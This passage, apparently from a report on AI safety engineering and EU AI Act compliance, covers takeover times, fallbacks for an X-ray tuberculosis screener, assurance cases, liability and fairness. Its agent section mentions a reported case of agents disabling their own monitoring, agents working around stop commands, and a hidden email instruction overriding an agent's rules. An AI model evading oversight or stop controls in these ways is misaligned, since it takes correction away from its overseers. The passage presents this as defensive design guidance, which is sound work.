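Drivers with long takeover times may have been able to respond sooner. In the experiment where they averaged almost 20 seconds, a countdown gave them a minute. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds when drivers had three seconds and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. Drivers use some of the extra time to look around first. Under severe time pressure, they respond quickly but tend to overreact, so a short takeover time can be a bad sign. The usual measure records only when a driver first deliberately moves the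 wheel or brake, not whether that was the right movement.

An average is also a poor basis for design because some drivers take far longer than others. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2 and the long tail of slow responses that the studies typically find (a log-normal distribution). If the car gives drivers seven seconds, about 4% will be too late, and with ten seconds, about 1% will. These warning times are close to the limits in two earlier reviews. Less than seven seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver according to one, and ten is adequate according to the other. Warning drivers much earlier adds little safety, and they may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest adapting the warning time to the driver and the situation, though nobody has yet tested their hypothesis about how to set it.

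A car that cannot rely on the driver to respond in time needs a fallback that works without a response, such as slowing down and stopping. The software in the screening clinics needs one too, but its deadline is the moment the patient leaves. If a radiologist has not read a doubtful X-ray by then, the software should prompt the nurse to take a sputum sample. A slow reply then leads to one extra laboratory test. Without this default, the patient might go home and never return.

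### Limits and stop functions for AI agents

An agent can do harm through any tool it can use, so the simplest protection is to give it few tools. An agent that arranges follow-up appointments for the health service needs to read and edit the appointment calendar, but it doesn't need to open medical records or change the X-ray system's threshold. It should have a separate account with its own password, which expires when the task ends.

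The limits have to be in the calendar software or the operating system. An instruction such as "do not open medical records" is only more text for the model to process, and a hidden instruction in an email could override it. Like the supervisor in TR 5469, permissions restrict the agent's actions regardless of its reasons. They can also limit how quickly it does damage. If the agent can send only one letter every three minutes and staff notice a mistake within half an hour, at most ten patients receive a wrong letter.

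Developers can make an AI agent's actions reversible wherever possible. A calendar can keep every earlier version, deleted files can stay in a recycle bin for a month, and letters can wait in an outbox for an hour before they are sent. People then don't have to predict the agent's mistakes, only notice them in time to undo them. Some effects can't be undone, such as a patient having already read a false diagnosis.

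The system should ask a person to confirm any action that can't be undone. Too many requests produce the same fatigue as false alarms. If an agent makes 300 changes a day and only six are irreversible, a person can examine those six carefully, but if asked to confirm all 300 would soon approve them without reading. When the action is sending an email, the request should show the actual recipient and text, taken from the mail software, because the agent's own summary may be wrong.

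Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent from outside. Agents have at times weakened their own monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). A stop command that the model has to read and follow can fail for the same reason that made the stop necessary. For example, an agent that has misunderstood its task and works around every obstacle may also work around the command. The agent and its stop function would then share a common cause of failure.

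An external stop function ends the agent's program, blocks its network connection and cancels its passwords, using accounts that the agent cannot change. Cancelling the passwords is essential if the agent has started other programs or scheduled tasks, because these can continue after the main program ends. Permissions that expire unless a separate service renews them every few minutes add protection, because the agent loses access even if a broken connection prevents anyone from reaching it.

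Stopping an AI agent suddenly can itself cause harm. If an agent that is rescheduling patients has cancelled 40 old appointments but booked only 25 new ones, 15 patients have none. The calendar software can prevent this by treating each cancellation and the matching new booking as a single change, which either happens completely or not at all. The staff also need a log, stored where the agent cannot edit it, that shows which patients still need to be rescheduled. Before release, the developers should stop the agent at many different points in its work and check each time that a person can use the log to finish the task.

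## Judging whether the measures meet legal and ethical requirements

An auditor who examines the X-ray system receives test reports, heat maps, monitor settings and a fallback plan. Each of these can be sound without showing that the whole system is safe enough for the clinics. To show that, the developers need an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

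### Building an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a main claim, followed by smaller claims that support it, evidence for each smaller claim, and an argument for why the main claim follows from them. It should also list the objections that could defeat any of these claims. Engineers already write such cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants.

For the X-ray system, the main claim might be that version 2 is acceptably safe for deciding which adults in these clinics need a laboratory test, when used with the clinics' two types of portable machine. The argument covers the ways a person with tuberculosis could be sent home untested. The model could miss the disease or rely on a misleading clue, the software could score an unreadable image or file the score under another patient's name, and a doubtful X-ray could wait too long for a radiologist. The results in the table are made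 up.

| Claim | Evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags at least 91% of people with tuberculosis | It flagged 470 of 500 confirmed cases on the clinics' machines | Most of the 500 had a cough, and cases without symptoms may be harder to see |
| The score depends on the lungs | Scores hardly changed when the developers erased the text markers | The contrast typical of one hospital has no fixed place to erase |
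| Unreadable images get no score | The software withheld the score for all 300 damaged images | The developers chose the kinds of damage |
| The score goes to the right patient | No error occurred in 3,000 images | A rate just under 1 in 1,000 still means up to ten errors a year |
| No doubtful case goes home untested | Nurses took a sample in all 40 cases of a drill | The nurses knew it was a drill |

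The developers can answer an objection with more evidence, narrow the claim, or accept the problem as a remaining risk. Suppose 60 of the 500 people had no symptoms and the model flagged 51 of them (85%). More tests on coughing patients would not resolve the first objection, so the developers would have to improve the model or limit the claim to people with symptoms.

The argument can also have gaps. A flagged patient may be unable to cough up a sample, or the laboratory may lose the sample, and no row covers either case. An auditor should look for missing rows before checking the evidence in the existing ones.

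A long, well-presented safety case can still be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it already assumed that the Nimrod was safe. It is better if someone other than the developers writes the objections.

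### Technical documentation and conformity assessment

The AI Act requires technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which is a check before sale that a system complies with the law, but it does not require an assurance case.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum content of the documentation. Providers must describe the system's intended purpose, its version and its relation to earlier versions, the hardware and software it interacts with, the design choices, the training data, the risk management system and any planned changes. They must also include dated and signed test reports, the system's accuracy for particular groups of people, the reasons for choosing the performance metrics and a plan for monitoring after sale. Providers must keep the documentation for ten years, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes.

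The documentation has to include every item and also demonstrate that the system complies. An assurance case is a good way to demonstrate this because it explains how the items fit together. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, allows small and medium-sized companies to use a simplified form. The Commission has not yet created the form, which notified bodies will have to accept. Companies that use it must still do the tests.

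Most providers of Annex III systems, such as recruitment systems, assess their own compliance. A notified body assesses the X-ray system because it is a medical device, and since the amendment the AI Act's requirements are explicitly part of that assessment. The notified body can examine the training and test data, demand further tests, or run its own tests if the provider's are unconvincing. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model's parameters. A recruitment system that rejects thousands of applicants can therefore reach the market with less outside scrutiny than an X-ray classifier for a few clinics.

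### From legal articles to checks

An auditor also needs to know which checks belong to which requirement. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) assigns checks to eleven requirements: the European expert group's seven, plus risk management, quality management, technical documentation and record keeping. A check is either a control, which examines procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures how the system behaves. It applies to the data, the model, the processes or the final product. The table shows the paper's seven checks for technical robustness and safety, with an example of each for the screening clinics.

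| Check | Type | Target | Example in the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Test | Processes | Scoring very low-contrast images |
| Drift detection | Test | Data, processes | Comparing image contrast from month to month |
| Chaos engineering (causing faults on purpose) | Test | Processes | Cutting the network during a transfer |
| Fail-over architecture | Control | Processes, final product | Keeping a spare computer |
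| Red teaming | Test | Processes, final product | Paying experts to fool the model |
| Human fallback | Control | Processes, final product | Sending X-rays to a radiologist |
| Model calibration | Test | Model | Comparing scores with laboratory results |

The classification makes it easy to notice when a provider has submitted only procedures or only measurements of the model. However, several of the "tests" are checks that someone stress-tested the system or injected faults, so an auditor could tick them even if the system performed badly.

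The checks on human oversight have a similar gap, because all seven are controls. An auditor confirms that a person can take over but does not measure whether people do so in time, or how often a nurse corrects a wrong score. A drill would provide that evidence, and auditors can add one because Buscemi and colleagues describe their scheme as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) examines which risks the law's wording implies. It divides Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, which four AI specialists classified. Only 27 directly concern a risk specific to AI. Another 40 require a process, and 20 require a document. All 18 requirements in Article 9, on risk management, concern process, while six of the eight in Article 15 directly address AI risks.

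These counts do not show how much each requirement matters. The process requirements in Article 9 oblige a provider to look for every foreseeable risk, which may take more work than meeting all of Article 15.

The study's main result is a list of 40 risk sources. Of these, 17 concern data, such as wrong labels; 13 concern people's interaction with the system, such as automation bias; and 10 are technical, such as data poisoning. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the requirements do not explicitly address distribution shift, the problem that made the older X-ray model miss 50 people a year. An auditor would have to look for it under "insufficiently representative data" or "lack of robustness". The list is meant as a minimum to start from, so using it as a complete checklist would be a mistake.

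The four specialists came from the same institution and agreed least about which requirements concern AI risks, so lawyers might produce a different list. The list describes the law as of May 2026. Three of its entries, on the leakage, misuse and unauthorised viewing of sensitive data, come from Article 10(5), which the July amendment deleted. The same safeguards are now in the new Article 4a, which is outside the range of articles the study covered.

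### Questions that a provider cannot answer alone

A provider that builds on another company's model may be unable to complete the documentation. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, developed with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The questions cover a recruitment system in which an outside language model reads CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist.

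The provider can answer many of these by experiment. For example, it can remove one entry from a CV and see how the score changes, or compare the scores of invented applicants who differ in a single trait. Other questions require information that only the model's supplier has:

- Can the provider see the whole computation behind a score, including the steps that the outside model performs?
- How does the outside model transform a CV when it prepares the data, and what might it distort?
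- Which changes or faults in the supplier's model could cause errors in the recruitment system?

The law contributes to this gap. Suppliers of general-purpose models must give the authorities a detailed account of their training methods and design choices, but companies that build on the models receive only a more general description. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these suppliers largely keeps this division. The written agreement between supplier and provider could close the gap, and the July amendment explicitly added AI models to the products this agreement must cover. But a small recruitment company has little bargaining power against a large AI developer, and Punzi and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office has not yet published its recommended contract terms.

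The provider can reduce its dependence by using a fixed version of the model and repeating its tests before switching to a new one. An auditor should accept "unknown" as an honest answer but not count it as a pass. For instance, if nobody knows whether the training data contained past hiring decisions, the provider has to test for their effects and record the remaining uncertainty as a risk.

Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated their 488 questions with companies in practice, so it is unclear whether the questions lead to better systems or only to more documentation. One question asks how the provider defines and measures "acceptable residual risk", but the AI Act does not specify how to do either.

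### When the remaining risk is acceptable

Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the residual risk of each hazard and of the system as a whole must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act sets no numerical threshold. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets this rule through the safety engineering principle "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

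Suppose the improved X-ray system has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 90% in the clinics. It misses 12 of the 200 people with tuberculosis each year and sends 1,168 people for a laboratory test. The table compares three ways to find more cases, using invented figures and assuming that the laboratory test makes no mistakes.

| Further measure | Extra cases found | Extra tests | Tests per extra case |
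|---|---|---|---|
| Also test people without a flag who have a long-lasting cough | 6 | 300 | 50 |
| Lower the score threshold (96% sensitivity, 80% specificity) | 4 | 984 | 246 |
| Test everyone | 12 | 8,832 | 736 |

Running fifty tests to find one person with a deadly, infectious disease is hardly disproportionate, so the developers could not call 12 missed cases acceptable without recommending the first measure. They would have a much better case for not testing everyone.

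Teichmann gives cost more weight than the text does. The duty in Article 9 to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" does not mention cost. The Medical Device Regulation is clearer, because it requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. The developers of the X-ray system therefore cannot reject a measure just because it is expensive. They could argue that 8,832 extra tests would overload the laboratory and delay treatment for people already flagged, since this would harm patients.

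Providers often compare their system with having no system at all. In the clinics, testing only people with symptoms would find about 100 of the 200 cases, while the X-ray system finds 188. That is a strong reason to use the system, but it does not excuse the provider for leaving out a cheap improvement. The judgement also needs regular review, because a risk that nobody could reduce in 2026 may be easy to reduce two years later.

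The people who accept the risk usually don't bear it themselves. For example, a manager at the company signs the risk assessment, but patients are harmed if the system misses their tuberculosis. An auditor should at least be able to see who made the decision and whether doctors and patients had a say in it.

### Monitoring, incidents and planned updates

Once a system is released, the AI Act requires its provider to keep updating the risk assessment with data from use and to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 days if someone has died. For medical devices, providers report most incidents under the Medical Device Regulation, which has similar deadlines, and only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act.

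When software misses tuberculosis on an X-ray, the error can easily go unrecognised as an incident. The patient goes home, a different hospital finds the disease months later, and nobody there knows that software had read the earlier X-ray. The developers need an agreement with the health service that it will tell them about such late diagnoses.

Device law also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in certain known problems, even if no single case would need a report. If the clinics normally hear of four late diagnoses a year and then hear of 11 in one year, chance alone would produce a count that high only about once in 350 years. The developers should investigate, for example by checking whether a machine has deteriorated.

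Fixing a problem in an AI system often requires a new version of the model, which could need a new approval. In 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve certain changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan together with the device. According to FDA guidance from December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If a later update follows the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

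For the X-ray system, the plan might allow retraining on images from new types of portable machine. When tested on patients who were not in the training data, each update would have to reach a lower confidence bound of 91% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity on every supported machine, and do no worse than earlier approved versions. The plan would describe how the clinics receive the update and return to the old version. Using the model for children would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

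Such plans remove a reason to leave a known weakness in place. However, the regulator approves the method before anyone has seen the results, and the manufacturer judges whether each update has passed. The acceptance criteria therefore have to be specific enough for an inspector to check those judgments later from the records.

Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they need no new assessment.

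### Missing records and product liability

Records also matter when an injured person goes to court. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. People can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

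A patient whom the X-ray system missed would struggle to prove a defect. A system with 94% sensitivity misses some people even when it works as promised, so one missed case is not proof. The patient also has no access to the test reports or the stored score. The directive therefore lets a claimant with a plausible case ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the records are missing, the consequences depend on why they are missing.

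| What happened to the record | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer has it but does not disclose it as required | The court presumes that the product was defective |
| The product lacked a logging function that the law required | The court presumes that the product was defective |
| The manufacturer deleted it after the legal minimum period | No automatic presumption, but the court may still presume a defect |

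In the last case, the patient would have to show that a defect is likely and that proving it is excessively difficult. In the directive's recitals, the European Union names machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty and adds that claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, but that is hard without records.

The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A developer that deletes its logs after six months may therefore comply with the AI Act and still be unable to show which model version read a patient's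 X-ray, what score it gave and whether the monitor raised an alarm. Because these logs contain health data, the developer also needs a justification under privacy law for keeping them longer.

Manufacturers remain liable for defects that their updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A change control plan can let developers update a system without seeking a new approval, but it does not protect them from liability if an approved update harms someone.

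The directive does not help a job applicant whom a system unfairly rejected, because a lost job is not a type of damage it covers. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made some other claims easier, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for new rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Parliament was divided in October 2026 over reviving the liability rules.

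### Errors that fall on one group

A system can meet its overall threshold and still fail the people who need it most. Suppose several health services test the X-ray system on 1,000 people with tuberculosis, 100 of whom also have HIV. It flags 96% of the 900 people without HIV and 76% of the 100 with it:

(900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.76) / 1,000 = 0.94

The overall sensitivity of 94% is above the threshold of 91%. But the system is six times as likely to miss tuberculosis in people with HIV as in other patients. People with HIV make up 10% of the cases but 24 of the 60 misses, and tuberculosis is especially dangerous for them.

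Small tests cannot reveal such a gap. If a test included only ten confirmed cases among people with HIV and the system flagged eight, the true sensitivity for this group could be from about 44% to 97%. Punzi and colleagues include a question on whether the test sample is large enough for each group of interest. If the developers promise 91% sensitivity for people with HIV, they need as many confirmed cases from that group as they would for any other claim.

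The developers also need to know who has HIV, which is sensitive personal data. Article 4a allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. They must protect the data and not pass them on, and they must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. An auditor may be unable to repeat the calculation later, so the developers should keep the totals for each group, the test method and the model version, none of which has to identify a patient.

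Setting a lower score threshold for people with HIV would find more of their cases but send more healthy people with HIV for a laboratory test. It would also require patients to disclose their HIV status before the X-ray. Statistics can show how many errors each threshold produces, but it takes a value judgement to decide whether one missed case is worse than 50 or 250 unnecessary tests, and who should bear these errors.

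Equal error rates across groups do not guarantee that a system's flags are equally reliable for each group. Suppose a tuberculosis screening system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two districts, but 2% of people have the disease in one and 10% in the other. Its flags are correct 15.5% of the time in the first district and 50% of the time in the second. Alexandra Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that when a condition is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect classifier cannot have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags. Developers have to choose which kind of equality matters more, and they should explain that choice to the people affected.

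A reliable system can also be unjust. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' future medical costs, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those automatically selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Testing the software on noisy or unusual inputs would not have revealed the problem, because the fault lay in using costs to measure medical need, not in the accuracy of the cost predictions.

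### Purpose and consent

Some researchers nevertheless see working technology as the first condition of ethical AI. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that debates about AI ethics too often assume that the systems work, although many cause harm because they do not. Informed consent also depends on whether a system works. A patient who agrees to screening because the system is supposed to find 94% of cases has been misled if it finds only 75% on the clinic's machine.

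Critics reply that technical criteria can distract from whether anyone should build the system at all. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) made this point in *A Mulching Proposal*, a satire about an algorithm that selects elderly people to be turned into food. They make the algorithm fairer, more accountable and more transparent, but it still selects people to be killed. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European expert group, also objected in 2019 that the group's final guidelines no longer contained "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether, such as autonomous lethal weapons.

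The checks by Buscemi and colleagues show how a checklist can narrow an ethical question. For informed consent, the auditor only has to verify that "users" receive clear information and can give or withhold consent. If "users" means the people who operate the system, a nurse's consent would satisfy the check even if nobody asked the patients.

EU law considers purpose and consent, but mostly outside the robustness requirements. Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses, including certain forms of social scoring. The July amendment extended the ban to systems intended to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Making such a system more accurate or reliable would not make it lawful. For the many uses the Act permits, however, a provider can meet every requirement in Articles 9 to 15 without showing that the people affected want the system.

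The X-ray model could be used in a clinic or at a border with the same error rates. In the clinic, a patient can decline the X-ray, and a correct flag leads to treatment. A visa applicant who declines the X-ray or is flagged by the model may be refused a visa. If 10,000 applicants had the same rate of tuberculosis as the clinics' patients, the model would flag 980 healthy people. The developers could reuse most of their technical evidence for the immigration authority, but they would need a new argument for why those 980 people should bear the consequences of its errors.
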